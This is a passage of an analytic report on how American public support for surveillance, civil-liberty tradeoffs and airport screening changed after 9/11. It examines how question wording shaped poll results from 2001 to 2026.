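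The reversal did not last. Pew Research Center (2013) reported that the gap had narrowed to 5 points by late 2013. Two years later, "not far enough" led by 28 points, according to a Pew figure cited in the Benton Institute's *Americans feel the tensions between privacy and security concerns*.

Unlike the other four questions, this one measures how people judge current policy. Their answers can change when the policy changes, or when they learn more about it, even if their preferences stay the same. Someone who wanted moderate surveillance all along might have said "not far enough" in 2004 and "too far" after reading about the NSA in 2013. In 2015, more than 14 years after 9/11 and within weeks of the Paris attacks, a majority was again more concerned that policy had not gone far enough, which shows that a loss of public support for security measures can be temporary.

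Gallup asked a similar question about whether the Bush administration had gone too far in restricting liberties to fight terrorism. The share answering "too far" rose steadily while that administration was in office, from 11% in June 2002 to 41% in May 2006. Over the same period, the share willing to accept violations of their own liberties fell by only about 9 points, and nearly all of that drop came in the first three months. Much of the growing criticism after 2002 must therefore have come from people who had never been willing to accept violations.

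### The latest readings

In the week after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, Fox found that 43% were willing to give up some freedom and 45% were not. According to EPIC, this was the first time since before 9/11 that the unwilling had outnumbered the willing. A simple exponential decline with a half-life of 5.4 years would have put the willing at 42%, one point too low after more than a decade. The same curve was 8 points too low for July 2005, just after the London bombings, so the close match in 2013 may be a coincidence.

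Other polls from those weeks also found a cautious public. In a *Time* and CNN poll, reported in Techdirt's *TIME/CNN Poll Shows Increasing Number Of Americans Won't Give Up Civil Liberties* (2013), 61% were more concerned that new anti-terrorism policies would restrict civil liberties, while 31% were more concerned that the government would fail to adopt strong ones. On a similar question in January 2002, the split was 45% to 40%.

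Of the four series, only AP-NORC's continues into the 2020s. The share who think it is sometimes necessary to sacrifice rights fell from 64% in 2011 to just over half in 2015, then barely moved for six years. In March 2023 about half held that view and 50% did not, the lowest support in the series, but the change since 2021 is within the margin of error. AP-NORC interviewed by telephone in 2013 but by 2021 was using a standing panel whose members answer online or by phone, and some of the decline since 2011 may come from that switch. The series has no reading from before 9/11 or from the decade after it, so it cannot be used to calculate a half-life.

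None of the four questions appears to have published results from 2024, 2025 or 2026. Gallup's series ends in June 2015. The closest recent evidence comes from Change Research's *Voter Views on September 11, 25 Years Later* (2026), which asked 2,045 registered voters in August 2026 about the resources spent on fighting terrorism over the past 20 years. Of those voters, 31% said the country should have spent more, 31% said about the same amount, and 25% said less. The question did not mention civil liberties, so the answers can't show whether people would still give any up.

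## Why did polls taken at the same time disagree?

In the summer of 2011, three national polls measured Americans' willingness to sacrifice liberties for security and got 25%, 40% and 64%. All the interviewing took place within 25 days. Gallup, which got the lowest figure, did its interviews while AP-NORC, which got the highest, was still doing its own. Neither news nor sampling error can account for a gap of 39 points. The pollsters were asking people to accept different things:

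| Poll | Dates in 2011 | What people accepted or rejected | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 11–14 August | "All steps necessary" against terrorism, even if they violate your basic civil liberties | 25% | 71% |
| Pew | 17–21 August | The average person will have to give up some civil liberties | 40% | 54% |
| AP-NORC | 28 July–15 August | The government sometimes has to sacrifice some rights and freedoms | 64% | 33% |
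| AP-NORC, same interviews | 28 July–15 August | Keeping citizens safe from terrorists matters more than protecting their rights | 35% | 54% |

AP-NORC's question about sacrifice is the easiest to agree with, because the only alternative is "never." Anyone who thinks even one case is justified, such as a bag search at a stadium, falls in the 64%. The 33% who said "never" are a better-defined group, because they ruled out every case.

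Gallup's question made it much harder to choose security over liberty. Respondents who did so had to accept steps with no stated limit and a violation of their own basic liberties. The alternative was also attractive because the government would still act against terrorism but stop short of violating anyone's liberties. Someone who wanted tough security could choose that option without feeling that they had given up any security.

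Pew asked for a prediction, so its 40% includes people who expected a sacrifice and disliked the idea.

A person who likes street cameras but objects to wiretaps could honestly say yes to AP-NORC and no to Gallup. If everyone who accepted Gallup's terms would also have accepted AP-NORC's milder ones, then in 2011 about a quarter of the public would have accepted almost any measure, a third would have accepted none, and the remaining four in ten would have decided case by case.

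The best evidence that wording caused the gap comes from within the AP-NORC poll. *Balancing act* (Tompson, Agiesta and Benz, 2013) reports that when interviewers asked in 2011 which goal was more important, 54% chose protecting rights and freedoms and 35% chose safety from terrorists. Yet 64% of the same people had called some sacrifice necessary, so at least 18% gave both answers. The headline of *Poll*, a CBS News story about the survey, was that some freedoms were OK to trade, but the survey could also have supported a headline that Americans put freedom first.

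Answers to the two questions also differed in how closely they were related to fear. AP-NORC found that people who worried about their families becoming victims of terrorism were no more likely than others to call sacrifices sometimes necessary. But 48% of the worried put safety ahead of rights, compared with 22% of those who did not worry much. A decline in fear would therefore probably change answers about priorities more than answers about whether sacrifice is ever necessary.

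Even polls on a specific measure disagreed that month. Pew Research Center's *Ten Years after 9/11* (2011) found that 57% favored requiring all citizens to carry a national identity card to show to police. AP-NORC asked about almost the same requirement and found 47% in favor. One likely reason is that AP-NORC, at least in the 2013 version of its poll, let people say they neither favored nor opposed a measure. Pew offered only "favor" and "oppose," which pushes people with weak views to take a side.

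### The effect of the word "your"

Comparisons between pollsters leave some doubt, because their samples, dates and earlier questions differ too. Pew removed that doubt with two split-sample experiments, which Corning and Singer describe. In August 2002 and December 2006, half the respondents heard a question about letting the government monitor "your personal telephone calls and e-mails." The other half heard the same question without "your." Pew did the same with credit card purchases:

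| Share in favor | August 2002, with "your" | August 2002, without | December 2006, with "your" | December 2006, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring calls and e-mails | 22% | 33% | 22% | 34% |
| Monitoring credit card purchases | 32% | 43% | 26% | 42% |

Dropping one word raised support by 11 to 16 points. Each half-sample had roughly 500 people in 2002 and 750 in 2006, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 points. Corning and Singer conclude that people care more about the privacy of their own information than about privacy in general. CBS News and the *New York Times* similarly found that far more people would allow monitoring of "Americans the government is suspicious of" than of "ordinary Americans." Most respondents presumably considered themselves ordinary Americans.

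The effect of wording is large compared with the changes in support over time. When the question included "your", support for monitoring calls and e-mails fell by 4 points, from 26% in September 2001 to 22% in August 2002. A reader who compared that 26% with the 34% from December 2006, when the question was worded differently, would conclude that support had risen by 8 points in five years. Pew avoided this mistake in its 2011 summary by leaving the September 2001 column blank for both kinds of monitoring.

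The experiments suggest that question wording affects trends less than it affects levels of support. Between 2002 and 2006, support for monitoring calls and e-mails stayed at 22% when the question included the word "your" and went from 33% to 34% when it didn't. On credit cards, support fell 6 points in one version and 1 point in the other, but half-samples of this size are too small to distinguish those two trends.

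The word "your" explains only part of the largest gaps between pollsters. In September 2001, 54% of Harris respondents favored expanded monitoring of cell phones and e-mail, about twice the 26% that Pew had found a week earlier. The later experiments suggest that Pew's use of "your" accounts for perhaps 11 of those 28 points. Harris had also introduced its list as powers for dealing with "people suspected of terrorist activity," and said the monitoring was "to intercept communications." Its respondents could therefore picture the government reading a terrorist's e-mail, instead of their own as in Pew's question.

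### Four polls on the telephone records program

When the NSA's telephone records database came to light in May 2006, four polls asked about it within eight days:

| Poll | Dates in May 2006 | Sample | In favor | Against | What the question mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News/*Washington Post* | 11 | 502 adults | 63% | 35% | Tens of millions of Americans; finding terrorism suspects; no listening or recording |
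| Fox News | 16–18 | 900 registered voters | 52% | 41% | Detecting terrorist activity; no listening or recording |
| CBS News | 16–17 | 636 adults | 51% | 44% | Reducing the threat of terrorism |
| Gallup/*USA Today* | 12–13 | 809 adults | 43% | 51% | Investigating terrorism; three large phone companies; a database of billions of numbers |

Corning and Singer attribute the differences to what each question emphasized. Gallup mentioned terrorism only at the start of a long question, then focused on the phone companies and the size of the database. CBS and Fox used more menacing phrases, such as "threat of terrorism," and about half their respondents approved. ABC mentioned terrorism twice and told respondents that nobody was listening to the calls.

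The Fox question, as Corning and Singer print it, also included that reassurance, although they describe ABC's question as the only one that did. Fox got 52%, so the reassurance alone can't explain ABC's 63%. ABC also asked whether the program was an "acceptable" way to investigate terrorism, while the others asked whether people approved of or supported it. Someone can find a program acceptable without liking it, so ABC's question may have been easier to say yes to.

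Timing is another possible explanation, but the polls were at most a day apart. ABC did all its interviews on the day the story broke, and *Newsweek* did its interviews on that day and the next. Only 41% of *Newsweek*'s respondents called the program a necessary tool against terrorism, while 53% thought it went too far in invading privacy. Other questions that month produced an even wider range of results. In a Winston Group poll, 60% supported continuing the program after being given the argument that "we must do whatever we can within the law" to prevent another attack. CBS asked whether phone companies should share their records with the government or whether that was an invasion of privacy, and only 32% said the companies should share them.

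The questions differed in several ways at once, and the polls were not split-sample experiments, so nobody can say how many percentage points each phrase accounted for. The safest reading of the polls together is that the public was divided and many people had no settled view of a program they had just heard about.

One group's support seems to have been firmer. When Gallup asked the 43% who approved of the program for their reason, 69% chose the view that investigating terrorism was more important than protecting civil liberties over the view that the program did no serious harm to liberties. That is about 30% of all adults. Five months earlier, 31% had told Gallup that the government should take all necessary steps even if those steps violated their liberties. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that roughly three in ten Americans would have backed the program under almost any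 description.

### How easily arguments moved people

Darren Davis tested how firmly people held their views in a telephone survey of 1,448 adults that ran from mid-November 2001 to mid-January 2002. Interviewers asked whether the government should detain noncitizens suspected of belonging to a terrorist organization for as long as it takes, or whether nobody should be held for long without a formal charge. Respondents split about evenly. Interviewers then gave each person an argument for the other side and asked the question again.

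Even within months of the attacks, supporters and opponents of detention were about equally easy to sway. When researchers asked supporters to suppose that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time without charge, about 42% moved toward civil liberties. When they asked opponents to suppose that detention would prevent the suspects from committing other crimes, 43% moved toward security.

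These figures overstate the arguments' effect because some people moved in the opposite direction. About 17% of the supporters hardened their position after hearing about innocent detainees, and 23% of the opponents hardened theirs. The net shift was therefore about 25 points among supporters and 20 among opponents. Davis also counted any movement, including by people who did not change sides.

Even so, a poll that included one of these arguments could have produced a very different result. Suppose half of the people whose views moved toward the other side switched to it. Support for detention would then fall from about half to below 40% in a poll that mentioned only the danger to innocent people, and rise to nearly 60% in one that mentioned only the danger of further crimes.

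Opinions about racial profiling by police were firmer. Most respondents opposed it, and 70% of the opponents did not change their position when interviewers asked them to suppose that some racial or ethnic groups were more likely to commit crimes. The minority who supported profiling were less steady. After hearing that it could lead to unequal treatment, about 39% of them probably moved toward civil liberties and 12% toward security. Davis's summary table lists the 39% as moving toward security, but his breakdowns of the same answers by ideology, race and personality show that group moving toward civil liberties, so the table's headings are probably reversed for that row.

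### Did people have opinions of the Patriot Act?

Some of the instability may come from people who had no opinion until an interviewer asked for one. Earlier researchers had shown that people will give opinions even on issues the researchers made up. Best and McDermott, in *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* (2007), used several experiments to study what polls report about a real law that most of the public knew little about, the Patriot Act. They warn that pollsters can end up manufacturing public opinion instead of measuring it. When President Obama signed a four-year extension of the act in 2011, The New Republic's *On The Patriot Act, The Polls Say Everything* drew on their work to explain why it was hard to say what Americans thought of the law.

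Poll results depend partly on whether people are given the option to say they don't know. In December 2002, a *Los Angeles Times* poll asked about a Defense Department plan to compile phone calls, e-mails, medical records and other personal data into one database. In that poll, 31% were in favor, 36% were opposed, and 28% said they hadn't heard enough to judge. Two months later, another poll asked about government searches of existing databases without offering that option, and 49% called the searches appropriate while 42% called them inappropriate. The programs differed, but Corning and Singer attribute the second poll's higher figures on both sides to the missing option.

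People who know little about a subject also depend heavily on the pollster's description of it. In late September 2001, 86% told Harris they favored using facial recognition to scan for suspected terrorists. Days later, Harris polled for Identix, a company that sold fingerprint scanners, and described facial scans as more prone to error and as working without a person's permission or knowledge. Only 28% rated the technology extremely or very valuable for airports, and another 44% called it somewhat valuable. The two polls used different answer scales, so the drop from 86% can't be measured exactly, but the second description clearly dampened enthusiasm.

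Changing the wording shifted answers by nearly the same amount, 11 or 12 points, in two Pew experiments more than four years apart. Random answers would not have produced such similar gaps. Many respondents seem to have had consistent concerns, such as stopping terrorists and keeping the government out of their own e-mail, and the wording brought one or the other to mind. A single poll can't distinguish these respondents from people with no opinion.

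### What a single poll can establish

A single poll can show how many people accept a particular tradeoff as worded, but it is much weaker evidence that a majority supports a policy. A single word changed results by 11 to 16 points in Pew's experiments, and four descriptions of the telephone records program produced results 20 points apart, so a majority of 55% or 60% could easily be a minority under another reasonable wording. Even a very large majority may depend on the wording. In September 2001, 81% told Harris they favored closer monitoring of bank and credit card transactions, but only 40% told Pew that the government should be allowed to monitor "your credit card purchases."

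Wording also affects how long a majority appears to last. The invented measure with a 30% baseline, from the start of this report, had majority support for about eight months. A friendlier wording that raised every reading by 11 points would extend that to 22 months, and a harsher one that lowered every reading by 11 points would shorten it to about two weeks.

How long a majority appears to have supported a policy therefore depends as much on the wording of the question as on the policy itself. More dependable estimates come from asking about the same measure in both favorable and unfavorable terms and treating the results as a range. For the telephone records program, support ranged from about 40% to a little over 60%.

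## Which surveillance measures lost support, and which kept it?

Most of the surveillance measures that Americans backed in September 2001 still had majority support five years later. The clear exception was the monitoring of phone calls and e-mails, which lost its majority within six months. The best evidence is a list of measures that the Harris Poll read to national samples of adults eight times between September 2001 and July 2006. Interviewers introduced the measures as powers for dealing with suspected terrorists, warned that they would also affect civil liberties, and asked whether people favored or opposed each one. Corning and Singer print the whole series:

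| Share in favor | September 2001 | March 2002 | Lowest reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger checks on travelers | 93% | 89% | 81% (June 2005) | 84% (February 2006) |
| Undercover work in suspected groups | 93% | 88% | 76% (June 2005) | 82% (February 2006) |
| Stronger checks at government and office buildings | 92% | 89% | 82% (February 2003) | 85% (February 2004) |
| Facial recognition to find suspected terrorists | 86% | 81% | 77% (February 2003) | 80% (February 2004) |
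| Secure ID for access to computer systems | 84% | 78% | 75% (February 2003) | 76% (February 2004) |
| Monitoring bank and credit card transactions | 81% | 72% | 61% (July 2006) | 61% (July 2006) |
| A national ID system for all citizens | 68% | 59% | 56% (February 2004) | 64% (February 2006) |
| More cameras on streets and in public places | 63% | 58% | 58% (March 2002) | 70% (July 2006) |
| Monitoring internet chat rooms and forums | 63% | 55% | 50% (February 2004) | 62% (July 2006) |
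| Monitoring cell phones and e-mail | 54% | 44% | 36% (February 2004) | 52% (July 2006) |

The last readings have different dates because Harris asked about fewer measures over time. Its July 2006 poll repeated only four, according to the Harris release reprinted by LawFuel (2006), a legal news site.

Support for all ten measures fell in the first six months. Average support went from 78% in September 2001 to 71% in March 2002, then slipped to 69% by February 2003 and 67% by February 2004. Like fear and the general willingness to give up liberties, support for these measures dropped quickly and then leveled off.

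Support fell below 50% only for phone and e-mail monitoring. It started at 54%, and by March 2002 44% were in favor and 51% opposed. If support fell at a steady rate between the first two polls, it dropped below 50% in early December 2001, about eleven weeks after the attacks. The true date could be quite different, because the first poll showed only a narrow majority and had a margin of error of about 3 points.

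A majority was back in favor in July 2006, by 52% to 46%. Harris asked again in August 2011, and the Daily Herald's *10 years later, a look at safety, terror and security after 9/11* (2011) reported that 38% were in favor and 62% opposed. Support was still 70% for street cameras, 65% for bank monitoring and 61% for a national ID system. Harris ran the 2011 poll online, and its published results have no "not sure" answers, so small differences from the earlier polls mean little, but the 14-point drop since 2006 is harder to dismiss.

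Harris has no readings from before the attacks, so any estimate of how fast the increase in support for phone and e-mail monitoring faded depends heavily on the assumed baseline. Support fell from 54% to 44% in six months. If it was 30% before September 2001, the increase shrank from 24 points to 14, a half-life of nearly eight months. If it was 40%, the increase shrank from 14 points to 4, a half-life of just over three months.

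### Light burdens, and burdens on other people

Corning and Singer generalize from the Harris list that people are more willing to accept measures they think won't affect them, such as undercover work in suspected groups, and measures that are not much trouble, such as an extra check at the door of an office building. Phone and e-mail monitoring was the least popular measure in every Harris poll, by at least 9 points.

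This ranking existed before fear faded. In the Gallup poll taken three days after the attacks, 86% supported requiring everyone to go through a metal detector to enter an office building or public place, but only 33% supported making it easier for the authorities to secretly read people's mail or tap their phones. After the London bombings in July 2005, Gallup again found that most people accepted metal detectors and a national ID card but rejected more surveillance of e-mail and phone calls.

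A more direct test is to keep the measure the same and change who it applies to. Gallup came close to this in June 2002, as Kiefer describes in *Do Americans Want National ID Cards?* In that poll, 54% favored a law requiring all adults to carry a government ID card with information such as their fingerprints, while 83% favored requiring such cards only for immigrants who were not citizens. Each question went to nearly 700 people in the same week, so sampling error can't explain the 29-point gap. But federal law already required permanent residents to carry proof of their status, so a card for noncitizens was a smaller change, which may explain part of the gap.

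The results by ethnic group only partly fit the idea that people dislike burdens that fall on their own families and neighbors. Hispanic respondents were less likely than white respondents to support a card for immigrants only (78% against 87%), as one would expect. But they were more likely to support a card for everyone (65% against 53%), even though police might well have asked them to show it more often.

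CBS News made a similar comparison for phone calls and e-mails. In four surveys between April 2005 and May 2006, listed on the poll-results website PollingReport, it asked whether people would let government agencies monitor the communications of "ordinary Americans" to reduce the threat of terrorism. Between 28% and 30% were willing. When CBS asked about Americans "that the government is suspicious of," 56% were willing in April 2005 and 68% or 69% in the three 2006 polls. The question about ordinary Americans also said the monitoring would happen "on a regular basis," which may have lowered support, so the two questions aren't perfectly comparable.

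The CBS polls also help explain why Harris's figure for phone and e-mail monitoring rose from 37% in June 2005 to 52% in July 2006. Tolerance rose only for monitoring suspects, the people Harris had mentioned in its introduction. People had not become more willing to be monitored themselves. CBS's figure for monitoring ordinary Americans barely moved, and the share who told Pew that the government should be allowed to monitor their own calls and e-mails was 24% in January 2006 and 22% in December. Corning and Singer think the London bombings probably caused the upturn across the Harris list.

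### Identity cards and cameras

A national identity card kept majority support even though it would burden everyone. Pew Research Center asked about requiring all citizens to carry a card at all times and show it to the police on request. Nearly all of the lasting decline in support came in the first year, when it fell from 70% in mid-September 2001 to 59% in August 2002. Pew's next survey found 56% in favor and 40% opposed. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally supportive in that survey, but college graduates were split, while more than six in ten of those who had not gone to college were in favor. Support was 57% in both December 2006 and 2011.

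Support probably held steady because the burden seemed light. Most American adults already carry a driver's license, and the police learn much less from seeing a card than from reading someone's e-mail. The majority was not large, though, and it depended on how the pollster asked. In the AP-NORC polls, which offered a neutral answer, support was 47% in 2011 and 45% in 2013.

Street cameras were the only measure on the Harris list with more support at the end of 2006 than just after the attacks. Support rose from 63% to 70%, more than sampling error would normally produce. It was also broad. ABC News' *Surveillance Cameras Win Broad Support* (2007) broke down a July 2007 poll by preferred presidential candidate. Support for more cameras ranged from 62% among Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents who backed Barack Obama to 86% among Republicans who backed Rudy Giuliani.

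In March 1998, three and a half years before the attacks, CBS asked whether cameras on city streets were a good idea because they might reduce crime, or a bad idea because they might infringe on privacy. More than half of respondents called them a good idea and 34% a bad one. Corning and Singer report similar results when CBS repeated the question in April 2002, seven months after the attacks. Majority support for cameras may have lasted because it existed before 9/11. However, CBS asked about cameras as a way to reduce crime, so its 1998 result can't serve as a baseline for the Harris series.

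### Where the pattern fits less well

Support for monitoring bank and credit card transactions fell 20 points in five years, the largest drop on the Harris list. On Pew's question about credit card purchases, support fell 14 points over the same period. Customers would never notice this monitoring, so people evidently count a loss of privacy as a burden even when it causes them no practical inconvenience.

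Opinion on financial monitoring also depended on whose money was involved. In a June 2006 survey for the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation, 39% of Americans wanted the government to have more authority to monitor "citizens' banking transactions" and 58% did not. A few weeks later, after the press revealed that the Treasury and the CIA were searching international banking records, 65% told the *Los Angeles Times* that monitoring international transfers was an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. Corning and Singer conclude that support for financial monitoring held steady or slipped a little once people learned about the program.

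Support for measures that placed a light burden on people may seem to have lasted longer only because it started higher. By February 2003, support for the ten measures on the Harris list had fallen by an average of 9 percentage points. If each had lost exactly 9 points, support would have been 45% for phone and e-mail monitoring, 54% for internet forum monitoring and for cameras, and at least 59% for everything else. Phone and e-mail monitoring would have been the only measure to lose its majority, as it was in the actual poll.

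Losses up to that date ranged from 2 points for cameras to 14 for bank monitoring, and they didn't closely match the burden each measure imposed. Undercover work falls almost entirely on other people, yet support for it dropped 12 points, slightly more than the 10-point drop for phone and e-mail monitoring. The nature of the burden therefore explains a measure's popularity on any given day much better than how fast it lost support. How long a measure kept majority support depended most on its initial support.

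### Warrants, courts and Congress

Many people who supported surveillance also wanted Congress to authorize it. In the July 2006 Harris poll, majorities favored monitoring phones, e-mail and internet forums. But when Harris asked whether the president should be able to order such monitoring of suspected terrorists on his own, 62% said phone and e-mail monitoring should require authorization from Congress, and 66% said the same about internet discussions. Washington Technology's *Surveys* (2001) reported similar distrust in the first Harris poll, where 79% were at least moderately concerned that law enforcement agencies would abuse the new powers, even as large majorities supported them.

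Support for monitoring suspects was much weaker when pollsters specified that there would be no court order. After the government confirmed in December 2005 that it had been monitoring some communications without warrants, 56% told ABC News and the *Washington Post* that this was an acceptable way to investigate people suspected of involvement with terrorism. The figure was 54% in March 2006. In May, CNN asked about wiretapping conversations between US citizens and suspected terrorists abroad without a court order, and 44% thought the Bush administration had been right to do it while 50% thought it had been wrong. In a CBS poll that month, 69% said they would allow monitoring of Americans under suspicion, but the question did not mention warrants. Naming the Bush administration probably lowered support in the CNN poll too, because the president was unpopular by then.

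The same people could be comfortable with the powers in general. In the March poll, 62% wanted the FBI to keep the additional authority over surveillance, wiretaps and records it had received since 2001, up slightly from 59% the previous June.

### After the Snowden disclosures

Within days of Edward Snowden's first leaks in June 2013, CBS asked 1,015 adults about the NSA's collection of phone records. According to International Business Times' *Most Americans Object To NSA Surveillance Against 'Ordinary' Citizens*, 38% approved of collecting the records of ordinary Americans and 58% disapproved, while 78% approved of collecting the records of Americans suspected of terrorist activity. This 40-point gap in approval is about the same as the one CBS found in 2006 for monitoring calls and e-mails.

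In August 2013 AP-NORC repeated many questions from its 2011 poll, so the two surveys can show what changed. Opposition grew to nearly every kind of warrantless monitoring inside the country:

| Share opposed | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Listening to phone calls made in the United States | 65% | 71% |
| Reading e-mails sent in the United States | 55% | 62% |
| Monitoring US citizens' internet searches | 37% | 50% |
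| Monitoring public library records | 41% | 53% |

Support for analyzing transactions at US banks without a warrant fell from 55% to 48% between two polls taken two years apart. Tompson and colleagues report that more than seven in ten people favored cameras in public places in both polls, and that opinion on identity cards hardly changed. These results would be consistent with news about the NSA making people more protective of their private data without turning them against security measures in general. But opposition to random searches on trains and buses also rose, and other events between the polls could have contributed to the changes.

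Support was also already low before opposition increased. The Register's *Three in ten Americans urge feds to read their email* (2011) reported that in the 2011 poll, only about 30% would let the government read e-mails without a warrant, and nearly a quarter would let it listen to calls. On AP-NORC's questions, this kind of surveillance lacked majority support even before the leaks.

AP-NORC also asked in 2013 about the type of program that Snowden had exposed. Only 32% favored collecting records of calls made in the United States for possible use in future investigations, and 56% were opposed. Fewer still, 26%, favored collecting the content of e-mails and chats. In the secret court that oversaw the programs, no lawyer argued against the government. Only 12% favored this arrangement, while 68% wanted an attorney appointed to argue the other side.

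In both 2011 and 2013, 49% of Americans favored listening without a warrant to phone calls made in other countries, about twice the support for listening to calls at home. That support had fallen by March 2023, when AP-NORC found that fewer than a third supported warrantless monitoring of calls, e-mails or internet searches outside the United States. Even fewer supported it at home, and support for every type was lower than in 2011. The drop in support for monitoring abroad suggests that people didn't simply stop caring about surveillance once it fell on others.

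Some of that fall may come from AP-NORC's switch from telephone interviews to its panel, whose members mostly answer on a screen, where it may be easier to choose "neither favor nor oppose." But a drop of at least 16 points on foreign calls is large for a change of method alone, and it suggests that measures aimed at other people can also lose support, though more slowly.

### The lapse of Section 702

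The surveillance powers lasted much longer than majority support for them. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. The agencies also end up with the messages of Americans in touch with those foreigners, and the main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search for those Americans' messages. Congress extended the law several times, though most polls had long shown little support for monitoring Americans' communications.

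The authority for warrantless surveillance lapsed in June 2026, almost 25 years after the attacks. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the House of Representatives failed to pass even a short extension on 11 June. The bill needed a two-thirds majority but lost 198 to 218, according to DeCamp (2026), in *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*. Nineteen Republicans voted against it, and one of them, Thomas Massie, said his party's holdouts wanted a warrant requirement for US citizens. That demand matches what people had told pollsters since 2006, although a vote in Congress is a poor measure of public opinion.

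Collection under Section 702 did not stop when the law expired. A federal court approves it for a year at a time, most recently in March 2026, and the agencies may continue until that approval runs out, according to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). In November, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the restoration in the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

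## Did Americans go on accepting airport screening and ethnic profiling?

Americans accepted tighter airport screening after the attacks and still accepted it two decades later. Most also supported ethnic profiling of passengers at first, and on Pew's question that majority lasted until at least December 2006. Questions worded differently drew less support, and by late 2010 CBS News found more people against profiling than for it.

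In the Harris polls, support for stronger checks on travelers fell only from 93% in September 2001 to 84% in February 2006. In February 2002 CBS polling listed in Polling Report's *Air Travel*, 89% were willing to put up with longer and more intrusive searches. Only 4% thought airport screeners were going too far, while 36% thought they weren't doing enough. In June 2009, only 14% told Gallup that the country could drop its post-9/11 security measures, though that question was not just about airports.

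Support for stricter airport security had limits even in the first week after the attacks. Gallup's *The Impact of the Attacks on America* (2001) shows that 86% of Americans supported making passengers check in two to three hours before a flight, but only 51% supported a ban on all carry-on luggage, including purses and computers, while 47% opposed it.

People were also less comfortable with officials searching their records than their bags. In a 2006 *Time* poll that Corning and Singer cite, just over half would let airport security officials see passengers' travel history, credit card information and e-mail addresses, and 43% would not. In 2003, 54% thought the risks of a "smart card" that stored travelers' personal information outweighed its benefits, while 27% thought the opposite.

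Support for airport screening held up even though fear of flying fell by about half. ABC News/Washington Post's *Enhanced Scanners Win 2-1 Support, But Half Say Hands Off to Pat-Downs* (2010) reports that 59% of people worried about air travel because of terrorism on 13 September 2001, 33% in February 2002 and 30% in November 2010. In the 2010 poll, support for body scanners was 15 points higher among the worried than among the rest. If worry made the same difference to support for screening in 2001, the fall in worry would have lowered that support by only about 4 points.

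### Did people think the searches worked?

Many people who accepted the searches doubted that they did much good. In an April 2002 Fox News poll, 41% of registered voters said random frisks and bag searches at airports were "mostly for show," while 45% said they were effective ways to prevent terrorism.

CBS got more favorable answers in 2006 than Fox had in 2002 when it asked how effective passenger screening was. In January, 24% said "very effective" and 53% "somewhat effective," and in August the figures were 21% and 61%. This doesn't show that confidence had grown, because Fox made people choose between two extremes, while CBS offered a middle answer that suited people with doubts. Corning and Singer see no sign that confidence fell, and suggest that the lack of further terrorism involving airliners may have helped sustain it.

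People who doubted the searches didn't necessarily oppose them. A month before the Fox poll, 89% had told Harris they favored stronger checks on travelers. Someone who thought random frisks were for show might well have wanted stricter searches, not fewer. Gallup also found more confidence in some measures than in others, with 94% saying that screening all checked luggage would be at least somewhat effective, compared with 67% for a ban on carry-on bags.

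### Body scanners and pat-downs in 2010

Airport screening put public patience to its biggest test in 2010, nine years after the attacks. On Christmas Day 2009, a Nigerian man had tried to blow up a flight to Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, was soon adding about 60 full-body scanners a month, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). In the fall of 2010, it introduced a more intimate pat-down for passengers who refused a scan or whose scan showed a possible problem. Screeners had previously touched sensitive areas only with the back of the hand, but now used their palms and fingers.

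Critics called for a boycott of the scanners over Thanksgiving, and pollsters rushed to measure the anger. The results varied widely. The table includes a poll from YouGov's *Thanksgiving Travel and Full Body Scans*:

| Poll | Dates in 2010 | Scanners, for and against | Pat-downs, for and against | What the question mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | January | 74% and 20% | | Finding hidden weapons; seeing through clothing |
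| CBS News | 7–10 November | 81% and 15% | | Machines that "electronically screen" passengers |
| ABC News/Washington Post | 21 November | 64% and 32% | 48% and 50% | Images of the naked body; touching of the groin and breast |
| YouGov | November | 41% and 40% | 70% against | A detailed picture of the body; touching of genitals and breasts |
| CBS News | 29 November–2 December | 76% and 19% | 57% and 40% | Whether pat-downs were too intrusive |

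Scanners were more popular than pat-downs in all three polls that asked about both. Each measure got less support the more graphically pollsters described it. YouGov's online respondents reacted especially strongly to the description of the pat-down, with 70% supporting the traditional version but 70% opposing the new one.

Support for airport body scanners fell 5 points between two CBS polls, from 81% to 76%, during the 2010 controversy over TSA screening. A Zogby poll taken on 19–22 November, a week before the second CBS poll, suggested a larger shift. EPIC's *Majority of Americans Now Oppose Body Scanners and TSA Pat Downs* (2010) reported that 61% opposed the scans and pat-downs, and that 52% thought they would not prevent terrorism. The Los Angeles Times compared this result with CBS's 81% and saw signs of a shift in opinion. CBS's 5-point drop is a better measure of the controversy's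 effect on support for scanners, because Zogby polled online and reported a single figure for both measures, while CBS's earlier poll was conducted by telephone and asked about scanners alone. ABC found two-to-one support for scanners during the same four days as the Zogby poll.

Polls that asked about scans and pat-downs together didn't always find opposition. Rasmussen Reports' *Most Flyers Okay With Full-Body Scans, Pat Downs* found that 75% of voters who flew at least once a year thought it appropriate to require "some passengers" to have one or the other. As with phone monitoring, support was probably higher because respondents could imagine the burden falling on somebody else. In the last CBS poll, 57% said the pat-downs were not too intrusive, but the same share said they would be uncomfortable receiving one.

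### The people who had to go through it

In November 2010, 62% of American adults had not flown in the previous year, so the burden of airport screening fell on a minority. If that were the only reason screening was popular, frequent flyers should have opposed it.

In the ABC poll, 58% of people who flew at least once a year supported the scanners, compared with 70% of people who flew less often or never. Support for pat-downs was 44% in the first group and 52% in the second, a gap that could be due to chance in a poll of 514 people.

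*Most U.S. Air Travelers OK Sacrificing Privacy for Security* (Morales, 2010) describes a Gallup poll of 757 people who had flown at least twice in the past year. A scan didn't bother 57% of them, but the same share were bothered by a pat-down, and 75% would choose the scan over the pat-down. To prevent terrorism, 71% thought any loss of privacy from the two procedures was worth it.

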